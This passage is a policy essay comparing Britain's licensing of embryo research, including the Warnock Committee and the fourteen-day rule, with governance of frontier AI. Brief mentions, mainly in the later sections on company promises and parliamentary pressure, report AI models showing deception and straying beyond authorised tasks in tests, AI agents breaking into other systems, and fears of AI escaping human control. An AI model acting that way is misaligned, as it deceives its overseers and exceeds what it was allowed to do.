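# Lessons from embryo research licensing for governing frontier AI development

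## Embryo research, frontier AI and why the two are compared

Embryo research is the laboratory study of human embryos in the first days after fertilisation. In Britain, scientists need a licence from a public regulator to do it, and the law sets a point at which every experiment must stop. Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. A handful of companies build them, and none needs a licence to do so in Britain. Several writers, and several members of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, think the way Britain regulates embryo research holds lessons for how it governs AI.

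### IVF, embryo research and the British regime

IVF (in vitro fertilisation) means joining egg and sperm in a laboratory, usually to place the embryo in a womb. The patient takes hormones so that several eggs ripen at once. A doctor collects the eggs and an embryologist adds sperm. The embryos grow in an incubator for a few days, then the clinic transfers one and freezes any other good ones. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in July 1978. More than ten million have been born since, about 400,000 of them in the UK, according to the commentary site Seen & Unseen (2025).

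Patients who have finished fertility treatment sometimes donate their leftover embryos to research, and a laboratory can also get a licence to create embryos for study. Scientists hope to learn much of what nobody can watch inside the body, such as why many embryos that look healthy never implant. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, reports that many scientists hope to study embryos older than the law now allows, to learn about early human development, pregnancy loss and congenital disorders.

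In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, as amended (the HFE Act), makes it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses clinics and research projects and inspects their premises. The fourteen-day rule forbids keeping an embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The streak is a line of cells that marks the start of the body plan. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, told a conference in 2024 that every embryo counts, and so somebody must account for each one (*The Embryo and the Regulator*).

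### Who builds frontier AI, and what they do with it

The leading frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also train very capable models. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company, so a British licence for frontier AI would differ from a British licence for a clinic in Leeds.

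A developer can do four quite different things with a model, and people who talk about "regulating AI" often run them together.

The developer first trains the model, starting from a network with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. The developer runs text and other data through the network in batches, adjusting the weights after each batch so that the model predicts the data slightly better. Further rounds reward the model for useful answers and completed tasks. The result of training is a file of weights. Training can occupy large data centres for months, and its scale is usually measured by training compute, the number of calculations involved, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

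The company can then use the model internally before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment. Staff might have the model write code or run experiments, and outsiders may not know it exists.

A company may then sell access to its model. Customers send requests over the internet, the company's servers return the answers, and the weights never leave the company. The company can therefore refuse a request, look for signs of misuse, change the model or switch it off.

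A company that publishes a model's weights gives up all of those controls, and nobody can recall the copies. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and anyone with some skill can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Law can attach to any of these acts, and in Britain it applies earlier to embryos than to AI. Making an embryo needs a licence, whether or not anyone intends to place it in a womb. Existing regulators deal with most AI systems at the point of use, said Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister who answered for the government in the Lords in January 2026, according to the debate transcript on Westminster Brief. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does test models themselves, and the minister said it had tested more than 30, but it is not a regulator and relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. An embryo regime for AI would move the law from the use of a model to the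 making of it, which is a much bigger change than adding another regulator.

### Who has drawn the comparison

The comparison predates today's models. *AI in the UK* (2018), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, discusses a planned government centre for data ethics, for which the HFEA had served as an example. The report quotes written evidence from Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative peer, about a framework for "balanced regulation" that had let British citizens and businesses benefit from the technology. But the committee thought that a centre with statutory powers, modelled on the HFEA, would look rather like a regulator, and it warned the government against creating one by accident.

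Six years later, Verity Harding's *AI needs you* (2024) devoted a chapter to the idea. Harding, who is not the baroness, is a former global head of policy at Google DeepMind and has advised a British deputy prime minister. Her book compares AI with the space race, IVF and the internet rather than with the atomic bomb, the usual comparison for AI. The IVF chapter covers the Warnock Committee, the government inquiry of 1982 to 1984 under the philosopher Mary Warnock, whose report led to the HFE Act. According to a review in the Morning Star, a left-wing British daily, Harding argues that Warnock won agreement on rules during the culture wars of the 1980s, and that IVF stopped being a political target in Britain but is still fought over in the United States. Harding made the same case in an interview with the BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's think tank, where she also argued that talk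 of an AI arms race is dangerous because "we're making it true by using the analogy".

Harding is interested in how a country reaches a settlement. She explains in *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, a summary of the book, that she looks less at the technical details of her cases than at the political ones. This approach gives some reason to think that agreement on AI is possible, but no reason to think that an inspector could do in a data centre what an HFEA inspector does in a clinic. The *Morning Star*'s reviewer had another reservation, that the "we" who govern in the book are "very much official society", with no role for trade unions.

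The British Academy's *How the conversation around IVF has changed over 50 years* reports that the political scientists Sheila Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler find lessons for controversial technologies in general in what they call the "Warnock Consensus". They credit the regulator with setting many of the world's standards in human reproduction and adapting as the science advanced, which they regard as a rare, perhaps unique, achievement. If almost no other technology has had such a settlement, something particular to embryos, or to Britain in the 1980s, may explain much of its success, and a country that copied the institutions might not get the same result.

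Baroness Harding took the argument back to Parliament on 8 January 2026. The House of Lords Library had explained beforehand that the debate was about a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, that autonomous AI systems might escape human control. In her speech, which Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) republishes from Hansard, the parliamentary record, she argued that Warnock's committee settled public opinion on what ought to happen with embryos, not merely on what could happen. She said AISI does good scientific work finding out what models do, but nobody has the job of deciding what they should do. She wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to build a moral framework for that, and then a legal one.

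Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* records that on 26 January she asked the government directly for a similar commission on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds. Baroness Lloyd replied that AISI already studied the science and its implications with other institutes, that the approach was "bearing great fruit", and that AISI published its findings. Her reply was about science, although the question was about ethics, and it left the request for a commission unresolved.

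Three days later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, with support from the campaign group ControlAI. According to the Hansard text in Parallel Parliament (2026), he credited Baroness Harding with the Warnock argument and added to it by saying that Warnock proposed the 14-day limit when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. She therefore settled the moral question before the technology arrived, he said, "which is where we are with superintelligent AI". He also credited Baroness Harding with the point that the framework became a competitive advantage for Britain. She did not make that point in either of her January interventions, though her evidence to the 2018 committee comes close to it.

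The argument depends mostly on its claim about timing, which is half right. The Warnock committee was early on long embryo culture, since the Nuffield Council notes that scientists could not sustain embryos to 14 days until recently. But it was late on IVF itself. It began work in 1982, four years after Louise Brown's birth, when clinics were already treating patients. Frontier AI is in both positions. The models that companies now sell resemble IVF in 1982, which worked and had customers but was not covered by a statute. The superintelligence that worried Lord Hunt is more like the embryo at day 14, because legislators could still set rules for it in advance.

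His remedy also differs from Warnock's. Thompson describes embryo law as a bargain in which scientists may do the work so long as a regulator watches it closely. A moratorium on its own resembles only the time limit. Licensing, the other half of the model, came up later in the debate, when Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, listed ControlAI's proposals, which include a ban on deliberately building superintelligence, proof of safety before deployment, and licences for advanced AI. He rejected the government's focus on use, arguing that nobody can regulate the use of a system that is already beyond human control.

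Lord Clement-Jones also remarked, in the extract in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), that the Lords committee had recommended the Warnock approach eight years before and that nobody had followed it. But in the November 2018 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2018), he told the House as the committee's chairman that it wanted a shared ethical code and had proposed no new regulator for AI. The committee had therefore adopted Warnock's method of working out principles in public, but not the licensing authority that enforced them. People who invoke Warnock for AI may mean either the method or the licensing authority.

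Others in the January debate doubted the moratorium without dismissing Warnock. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher (a peer with no party), thought a moratorium could not be enforced but backed Baroness Harding's commission. He also wanted the government to consult on giving AISI a statutory footing, with a legal duty on companies to open their models for testing. Another peer objected that superintelligent AI would be far easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, so a one-sided halt would hand the lead to North Korea or al-Qaeda. That seems wrong for frontier training, which takes vast sums and very large data centres, but the objection is much stronger for copies of a finished model. The minister promised neither a commission nor a bill. Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill* shows that Lord Holmes of Richmond was still asking the government for an AI Act in June 2026.

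*New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, compares AI with medicines, financial services and climate policy rather than embryo research. Smakman and Davies chose sectors that already figured in policy discussions of AI and shared its difficult features: a small number of powerful companies, opaque systems, fast-moving products and uncertain effects. Embryo research shares the uncertainty but hardly any of the other features. An AI regulator might also need tools that these sectors have and the HFEA has little use for, such as stress tests of whether banks' capital would survive a hypothetical severe downturn. Smakman and Davies accept that no analogy for AI is perfect, and they observe that British regulatory regimes developed piecemeal in response to mounting harm. That history helps to explain why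 a committee that thought ahead about embryos appeals so much to peers worried about AI.

### Different things to protect

The sectors in *New rules?*, such as medicines and banking, also resemble AI in that they can hurt people, which is why Parliament regulates them. Embryo research law instead protects the embryo itself. Thompson traces this to the "special status" that Warnock gave the embryo, on the grounds that its potential to become a person entitles it to a degree of protection that no other human cells deserve. The law also protects the public conscience, the shared sense that a decent society does not allow some things even in a good cause.

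If a laboratory keeps an embryo until day 20 and then destroys it, it has done exactly what the law exists to prevent, even though no patient has suffered and nobody is in danger. If a company trains a model larger than some legal limit and the model turns out to be harmless, nothing bad has happened apart from the breach itself, because the limit was only a proxy for danger. The limit would fail more seriously if a model well under it helped somebody make a biological weapon.

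A moral line can therefore work once enough people accept it, but a safety line must also be in roughly the right place, and the evidence about where that is will keep changing. Other countries' rules also matter more for AI. If another country lets its scientists grow embryos to day 20, embryos in British laboratories are as well protected as before, whereas a dangerous model trained abroad can reach people in Britain the same day.

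The contrast has exceptions. The treatment side of the HFE Act protects patients, and Warnock defended it on those grounds in an interview on BioEdge, a bioethics news site. She argued that people desperate for a child are vulnerable, and that if critics find the field over-regulated, that is "a fault on the right side". Some demands about AI, meanwhile, concern conscience and consent as much as safety. One peer in the January debate cited a statement by 800 prominent figures that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is public as well as scientific consensus, and Baroness Harding's question about what AI should do raises similar concerns. Still, most proposals for frontier AI aim to protect people from harm, and a rule borrowed from embryo law has to be judged by whether it would do that.

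Anyone who wants to apply part of the embryo regime to frontier AI has to ask what made that part work for embryos, whether frontier AI meets the same condition and, if not, what could replace that condition. For example, the HFEA can account for every embryo because embryos are physical things that are kept in known incubators and cannot be duplicated. Frontier AI does not meet this condition, since anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. A regulator that cannot count copies might still be able to count the data centres large enough to train a frontier model.

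## From self-regulation to a statute

For twelve years after Louise Brown's birth, British doctors and scientists ran IVF and embryo research under their own rules. They wrote guidelines, then set up a body to license one another, and by the late 1980s their leading institutions were asking Parliament to take over. Frontier AI developers are now in roughly the same position as embryologists in the early 1980s, with published promises but no British statute, so it matters why self-regulation of embryo research gave way to a statute.

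### Guidelines without a law

The Medical Research Council (MRC), which distributes public money for medical science, had a chance to control IVF in 1971, when the physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe asked it for long-term support, but it refused. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) reports that the MRC and many doctors thought it unethical to transfer IVF embryos until somebody had shown that the babies would face no extra risk of abnormality. Refusing a grant does not stop researchers who can manage without it, and Edwards and Steptoe carried on. Louise Brown was born healthy seven years after the refusal.

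After the birth, the professional bodies filled the gap in the law. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, set up a working group in 1982. The same year, the MRC issued guidelines requiring a local ethics committee to approve any experiment on embryos. The weakness, as Wise (1994) points out in *A Study of the Issues Involved in the Legal Regulation of Human Embryo Research*, was that no law governed these committees, so their membership and decisions varied from one hospital to the next. In 1983 the ethics committee of the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists concluded that embryo research was a strictly ethical problem, not a matter for the law, and that doctors needed to be sensitive to public sentiment.

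Opponents of legislation argued that IVF was changing too quickly for a statute. One of them, according to Wise, was Ian Craft, a London IVF doctor who later gave the voluntary system its hardest test. The same argument is common in AI policy, and it has some merit. A statute written in 1979 might well have overlooked egg donation and embryo freezing, which produced live births in 1983 and 1984.

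### The Warnock Committee at work

Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?* reports a 2023 talk in which Peter Braude, an IVF doctor and researcher who lived through these events, joked that a government appoints a commission when it does not know what else to do. In 1982 the government appointed a commission chaired by Warnock, with fifteen other members. Its most senior scientist was Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist.

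Much of what historians know about the committee's methods comes from the sociologist Sarah Franklin, who searched for its files for ten years and found most of them in 2016 in a Department of Health store in Burnley. In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, Franklin (2019) counts eighteen meetings in less than twenty-one months. The committee devoted its entire 9 November 1983 meeting to embryo research. A tally of letters to the committee, ministers and MPs was near the top of the agenda. Eight letters supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos.

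The committee went on to recommend embryo research anyway. Peers who credit Warnock with settling public opinion therefore cannot mean that the committee found agreement in the letters it received. Letter-writers are a poor sample, and Franklin stresses that in 1982 nobody knew what the average citizen thought. But the committee was leading opinion at least as much as following it. It took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 submissions from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, but it never published them or explained how they had shaped its conclusions.

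The committee chose its questions well. At an early meeting the members agreed that when life begins was as much a matter of belief as of science, and they put the question aside. They asked instead how much protection the law should give an embryo, which people with different beliefs could bargain over. The staff then broke this down into eleven practical points, including whether scientists could make embryos for research, when experiments had to stop, whose consent they needed, and whether scientists could regulate themselves or Britain needed a new statutory body. Another briefing paper gave the members working examples by describing how Britain already controlled genetic manipulation, animal experiments and dangerous pathogens.

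Even so, seven of the sixteen dissented over embryo research, particularly over making embryos for it. The report, published in July 1984, made 63 recommendations, including that the embryo should have some protection in law, that research should stop at 14 days, and that a statutory body should license both research and treatment, backed by legislation rather than guidance.

### Powell's bill

Parliament's first reaction was hostile. The Lords debated the report on 31 October 1984 and the Commons on 23 November, and in both houses most speakers firmly opposed embryo research. Many borrowed their arguments from the abortion debate. Theodosiou and Johnson found an internal MRC memo, written between the two debates, that shows how quickly the opposition alarmed the scientists. The MRC was already drafting a plan for voluntary licensing with the Royal College, whose president was worried by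 the strength of feeling in the Lords. Several researchers wanted urgent work on public relations. According to the memo, Norman Fowler, the minister responsible for health, was worried about pressure for a moratorium and was thinking of asking the two bodies to start regulating themselves at once.

On 5 December Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a private member's bill, which is a bill brought by an ordinary MP rather than the government. It would have made it a crime to possess a human embryo except to help a particular woman become pregnant, and even then doctors would have needed the Secretary of State's authority to fertilise an egg. Anti-abortion MPs withdrew bills of their own to improve its chances. On 15 February 1985 the Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66 at second reading, the vote on a bill's general principle.

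Opponents of research also cited the Warnock Report. Petitioners whose text appears in Hansard (1985) for the same day welcomed the committee's view that the law should settle the embryo's status, then asked for a ban on the experiments that the committee had recommended allowing. Even a wise inquiry may not calm a dispute. Both sides used the report to argue their case, and it nearly led to a prohibition before it led to anything else.

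The bill failed because opposing MPs made long speeches until the time ran out. Scientists stayed up through the night in the corridors of Parliament writing briefs for them. The bill had won a majority in February 1985, and MPs in that Parliament never reversed that vote when debating the bill.

Some of those scientists stood to lose their own work. Braude, Martin Johnson and Hester Pratt had begun a five-year programme on human and animal embryos at Cambridge in 1984, with MRC money, and the bill would have outlawed much of it. They wrote to newspapers, lobbied ministers and joined forces with a birth control campaign. The MRC at first preferred a low profile, but after the February vote it assigned a member of staff to help with the lobbying. Johnson co-wrote the 2011 history, so it is partly a participant's account, although it draws on Powell's private papers as well as the campaigners'.

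The campaigners' best argument was preimplantation genetic diagnosis, a technique that hardly existed yet, in which an IVF embryo is tested for inherited disease before a doctor transfers it to the womb. Powell himself approved of it, which split his supporters. The chairman of a lawyers' anti-abortion group withdrew his backing because the bill would let doctors discard embryos with genetic faults. In an April 1985 poll, 32% supported embryo research, rising to 51% when pollsters asked about research that would help to eliminate genetic disease. By January 1988 the campaign's briefing for MPs had five lines on infertility treatment and 28 on preventing handicap. Powell and his allies, meanwhile, demanded to see actual projects. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that this pressure largely explains why research on embryo testing took off in 1986, although the basic idea dated from the 1960s.

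### The Voluntary Licensing Authority

The MRC and the Royal College founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority in March 1985, according to AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, which catalogues the College's archive. Braude remembered a first meeting some months earlier, three days before Powell's bill. The memo of November 1984 shows that at least the idea came before the bill. The Archbishop of York, who had sat on the MRC's ethics committee, told the Lords that the idea came from that committee, once public interest had made some control on research unavoidable.

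The authority licensed infertility treatment and research on eggs, sperm and embryos. A centre submitted its specific research proposals, and members of the authority normally visited before deciding. The chair, Dame Mary Donaldson, was neither a doctor nor a scientist. The authority's guidelines kept research within 14 days, and the members revised them every year. The operation was tiny, and a minister's answer in Hansard (1986) puts its cost for 1985–86 at £82,000, which the MRC and the Royal College were to share. The government kept its distance. When an MP asked about the first annual report, the health minister answered, also in Hansard, that his department had noted it "with interest".

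Lord Rea told the House of Lords that by early 1988 fifteen British centres were doing embryo research under the scheme. By 1989 the authority had approved 53 projects and declined one. Wise concludes from this that the authority was permissive and favoured research. That may be right, but the low refusal rate could also mean that local ethics committees stopped the bad proposals first, or that scientists did not submit them. Historians will struggle to find out, because the Royal College agreed in 1999 to destroy the unsuccessful applications in its archive.

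The hard case was Craft. He left the National Health Service in 1985, frustrated by cuts to his funding, and joined the Wellington Hospital in London, which had the biggest IVF clinic in the world. A doctor who transfers more embryos at once improves the chance of a pregnancy and also raises the risk of triplets or quadruplets, which endangers mother and babies. The authority settled on a maximum of four eggs or embryos. Craft argued vehemently against any such cap and did not respect it, and in 1987 the clinic briefly lost its licence, as Craig (2019), in *Craft, Ian Logan (1937–2019)*, recounts. (Craig's obituary names the HFEA as the body responsible, but that did not exist until 1991. The licence in question was the voluntary one.)

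Losing a licence did some harm to a clinic's reputation but did not make its work illegal, because no law required a licence. Montgomery (1991), in *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism*, wrote that the voluntary authority struggled with practitioners who were confident enough of being right to ignore their peers. Researchers who depended on MRC grants had a reason to stay on good terms with a body that the MRC had founded. Private clinics with paying patients had much less to fear, so the scheme was probably weakest there.

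### Why the scientists asked for a law

In December 1986 the government consulted on legislation and received almost 200 detailed responses. Lord Skelmersdale, the minister, gave the results in the Lords debate recorded in Hansard (1988). About 70% wanted an independent statutory licensing authority, 6% wanted direct control by the Secretary of State, and 3% preferred voluntary control. The Voluntary Licensing Authority itself was among the 70%. Hardly anybody in the debate said it had done its job badly, and several peers praised it warmly.

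The move to a statute was partly driven by fear. *Milestones in IVF*, published by Bourn Hall, the clinic that Edwards and Steptoe founded, describes a real concern that without an Act somebody would stop IVF and embryo research. Powell had come close, and other MPs had introduced bills since. A voluntary licence gave no protection against the next bill, whereas a statute that expressly allowed research up to a limit would be much harder to overturn.

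Scientists also wanted legal clarity. "It's ridiculous having to work without laws," Edwards told the *Guardian* in November 1985, and he asked for an authority answerable to Parliament. But he was also arguing at the time that the 14-day limit might be too strict where research could save lives.

In the 1988 debate, a peer said that the matter was too important to leave to scientists. Earl Jellicoe, the MRC's chairman, agreed, and added, "Funnily enough so do the scientists." He also pointed out that if Parliament fixed the limit, only Parliament could move it, which would restrain researchers and free them from the suspicion that they would edge it upwards.

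Opponents of embryo research also wanted a statute. The Duke of Norfolk, a leading Catholic layman, called the existing self-regulation "very genuine" but preferred a statutory authority, provided that the law forbade destructive experiments. By 1988 almost nobody was arguing against having a law, and the debate was about what it should contain.

This made the scientists' request risky. The government's White Paper of November 1987 offered Parliament two alternative clauses, one to license research and one that would in effect ban it, and left the choice to a free vote. The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo* said ministers had neatly sidestepped the decision, and noted that earlier votes suggested four in five MPs would give the embryo full human rights. The bill went to the Lords with both clauses. Meanwhile the voluntary body continued its work, taking the name Interim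 Licensing Authority in December 1988.

Five days before the Commons voted in 1990, Robert Winston's team at the Hammersmith Hospital announced the first pregnancies after embryo testing, in couples at risk of passing on a sex-linked disease. Winston thought the announcement decisively changed opinion in Parliament, and Braude has said much the same. Both had campaigned for research, and MPs had been hearing the case for it for five years, so the announcement alone cannot explain the result. But the Commons did side with the scientists, after a majority of nearly four to one had gone against them in 1985. The HFE Act became law in November 1990 and the HFEA opened in 1991.

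Jellicoe said that the voluntary body had laid firm foundations for the new regulator. Wise complains that the scientists' own rules had gone so far that the law could do little except make established practice official. Something similar could easily happen with AI, because if Parliament ever legislates, it will probably start from the companies' existing safety documents.

### What the AI companies have promised

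Most of those documents stem from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level of risk it would regard as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The frameworks of the leading developers rely on capability thresholds. A company names a dangerous ability, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model has it.

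This self-regulation is looser than the embryologists' was. The Voluntary Licensing Authority applied one set of guidelines to every centre, and its members judged other people's work. A frontier developer writes its own framework, runs or commissions the tests, interprets the results and can amend the framework when it likes. The nearest equivalent in IVF would have been Craft's clinic setting its own limit on embryos.

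The record so far is mixed. The main developers published frameworks, but some have since loosened them. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped the central pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, argued that it would not help anyone for one company to stop while its competitors pressed ahead. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before it published a safety report on the model. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused it in an open letter of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said it was meeting them.

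Kaplan's argument has some force, because a developer that halts alone falls behind and may make the world no safer. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, so it is a reason not to rely on voluntary promises at all. A licence that bound all developers would remove that excuse, at least within the territory where it applied.

There is one good example on the other side. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a flagship launch in a very competitive market because of its own tests, which is evidence that company safety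 standards are more than public relations.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is still weaker evidence for self-regulation than it looks. The company set the standard, ran the tests and interpreted the results, and no British authority could have stopped a launch. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale in November, so the decision delayed the company by weeks rather than years. The decision also came after the model had been built, whereas embryo law applies from the moment of creation. AI systems can cause harm before any decision about release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026.

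Like the voluntary authority's visits to laboratories, AISI's testing adds an outside opinion. But the authority could also refuse or withdraw a licence, which embarrassed a clinic even if it did not close it, whereas AISI does not issue approvals.

### The Asilomar principles and their critics

Some writers think expert self-regulation is the wrong starting point, however well it works. The usual precedent for self-regulation is the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists discussed recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had already voluntarily paused some of this work. About 140 of them, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, agreed on physical and biological containment for experiments, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made containment a condition of its grants. In January 2017 the Future of Life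 Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, held an AI conference at Asilomar that produced 23 voluntary principles.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the AI conference repeated the worst features of the 1975 one. The organisers chose the guests, so the people who build and fund the technology decided which dangers counted, and the public had no say. They say many of the principles, such as the call for "constructive and healthy" exchange between researchers and policy-makers, are too vague to apply. They think the process promoted the institute's preoccupation with the far future and strengthened industry's hold on AI policy. They also report that when some of the original organisers met again in 2000, participants concluded that the 1975 model no longer suited even biotechnology, because opinion had polarised and scientists now had commercial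 interests in the outcome.

Paul Berg, the biochemist who led the original effort, believed that it succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could address. Laboratories became safer and scientists avoided stringent regulation, though critics would say that avoiding regulation was the problem.

Berg's defence fits the biologists' 1975 rules better than the 2017 AI principles. The biologists matched specific precautions to specific experiments, and a funder that most of them needed then enforced the rules. The AI principles had neither feature. Capability thresholds are closer to what Berg admired, since they tie specific dangers to specific safeguards. But frontier developers raise their money from investors and customers, so no grant-giver can enforce the thresholds by withdrawing funds.

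The charge that the institute wanted to keep regulators out is less convincing. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Blue and Hogan themselves say the purpose was to give experts time to develop guidelines and regulation. Their complaint about democracy is stronger, though it would also apply to some of what Warnock did. Her committee was a small appointed group that never published its evidence. It differed in that the people it proposed to regulate had not picked its members, and Parliament argued over its recommendations for six years before voting on them.

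### Whether the same pressures exist for AI

A vote of 238 to 66 showed the embryologists how serious the threat to their work was. AI companies in Britain face no comparable threat. The peers who debated a moratorium on superintelligence in January 2026 did not vote on one, and the government has shown little interest in a statute. At the Labour conference that autumn, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his remarks along with the response of a lawyer who said that he was overstating the claim. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the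 usual consequence is a civil claim by the owners, not a ban.

Narayan's point about data centres matters more than his point about copyright, because it shows that a British ban might be little threat to developers. Braude and Johnson had their laboratory, grant and embryo donors in Cambridge, and Powell's bill would have ended much of their work there. When the White Paper revived the option of a ban, Lord Rea warned the Lords in 1988 that some of Britain's best scientists might well emigrate. Most frontier developers, by contrast, already do their largest training runs outside Britain. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the training of an image generator, but had to abandon that part of its case after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK. A company that trains its models abroad would care far less about a British law on training than about one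 that controlled access to British customers.

The wish for legal certainty is harder to judge. AI companies would certainly like more certainty about copyright, but a safety licence would not provide it. The embryologists wanted written permission to do something that a large part of the country regarded as killing. Frontier developers do not yet need permission for anything comparable. They also lack a body with the standing of the Royal College, which could speak for a whole profession and offer to discipline it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that several leading developers set up in 2023, shares safety research but does not license its members' models.

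Ministers have so far declined to set up an inquiry. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has talked instead of a new global code on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. A code between governments might be worth having, but it would not break a frightening subject into questions that Parliament could vote on, as Warnock's committee did.

This could change. Embryo research faced no serious threat of a ban in 1982 either. The threat came after Warnock's report brought the opposition into the open. An AI inquiry could have the same effect, and so could events. Breese describes growing pressure on the government after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in protest at the companies' conduct, and after reports that AI agents had attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. If companies came to expect a hostile law, they might find a licence attractive,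 as Jellicoe did.

The British timeline is awkward to apply to AI. Britain took twelve years to get from the birth of Louise Brown in 1978 to the HFE Act in 1990, and six of those came after the Warnock committee had made its recommendations. Twelve years from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 would be 2034. The delay was tolerable in the 1980s because, although well over a thousand British children had been born through IVF by January 1988, only fifteen centres were doing embryo research.

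## The fourteen-day rule

Lord Hunt's argument for a moratorium on superintelligence relied on a single provision of embryo law, the fourteen-day rule. It is the best-known part of the HFE Act and among the simplest. No laboratory came close to breaking it in its first 26 years, so its record of restraining research is shorter than its age suggests.

### What the Act forbids

The fourteen-day rule comes from section 3 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, under which no licence can authorise keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The section treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days at the latest, even if none is visible.

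The appearance of the primitive streak is the limit, and the 14 days are a backstop. If a streak appears on day 12, the experiment must stop that day. If an embryo develops slowly or never forms a streak, the scientist must still stop at 14 days, so disputing what the microscope shows cannot extend the experiment past that point. Nor can a licence authorise placing a human embryo in an animal, which blocks an obvious way round the rule.

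The day on which the process of creating the embryo began counts as the first of the 14 days. An embryologist who mixes eggs and sperm on 1 March must stop culturing the embryo by the end of 14 March. Laboratories usually call the day of fertilisation day 0, so the legal limit falls at the end of their day 13. The original wording counted from the day when the eggs and sperm were mixed. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* replaced it with the present wording, which also works for an embryo made by cloning, where there is no sperm.

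Time in storage does not count toward the fourteen days, because a frozen embryo does not develop. The Act defines storing as preserving an embryo by freezing or in any other way. If a clinic freezes an embryo on its fifth day and thaws it six years later, it is still biologically five days old, and a researcher has nine days left to study it. Without this exclusion, scientists could hardly use the embryos that patients donate after treatment, many of which have been frozen for years. The limit is meant to restrict how far an embryo develops, and counting days is only a convenient way to measure that.

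Under section 41 of the Act, anyone who breaks the limit faces up to ten years in prison, a fine or both. The maximum is two years for unlicensed work that a licence could have allowed, such as creating an embryo for research. Parliament evidently thought breaking the limit was much worse than failing to get a licence. Licensed scientists have a defence if they took all reasonable steps and exercised due diligence to avoid the offence. But the HFEA has no power to grant an exemption in advance, however good the experiment.

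### Why the line fell at day 14

Once the Warnock Committee had decided to allow research, it had to say when experiments must stop, and the biology offered a natural candidate.

In its first two weeks, an embryo consists mostly of cells that will form the placenta and membranes. The future body comes from a small flat disc of cells. At about day 14 or 15, a line called the primitive streak forms along part of the disc and fixes which end will be the head and which side will be the left. Cells then move through the streak and spread into three layers. One forms the skin and nervous system, another forms muscle, bone and blood, and the innermost forms the lining of the gut. BioNews' *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* gives the formation of these layers as one reason for the limit.

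The streak also marks roughly the end of twinning. Before it forms, one embryo can still split into identical twins. Afterwards a split is very rare and usually incomplete, which produces conjoined twins. Some philosophers have concluded that before day 14 no individual yet exists for research to harm, since the embryo could still become one person or two. Others reply that something can be one individual and still be able to divide, as a flatworm is one individual even though cutting it in half can produce two. The committee could use the streak as a limit without settling this argument, because people on different sides could recognise it as a real change in the embryo.

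Biology alone did not determine the exact day, and the committee received several suggestions. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed 17 days, when the nervous system begins to develop. The Medical Research Council preferred the end of implantation, when the embryo has finished embedding itself in the wall of the womb. The British Medical Association favoured 14 days.

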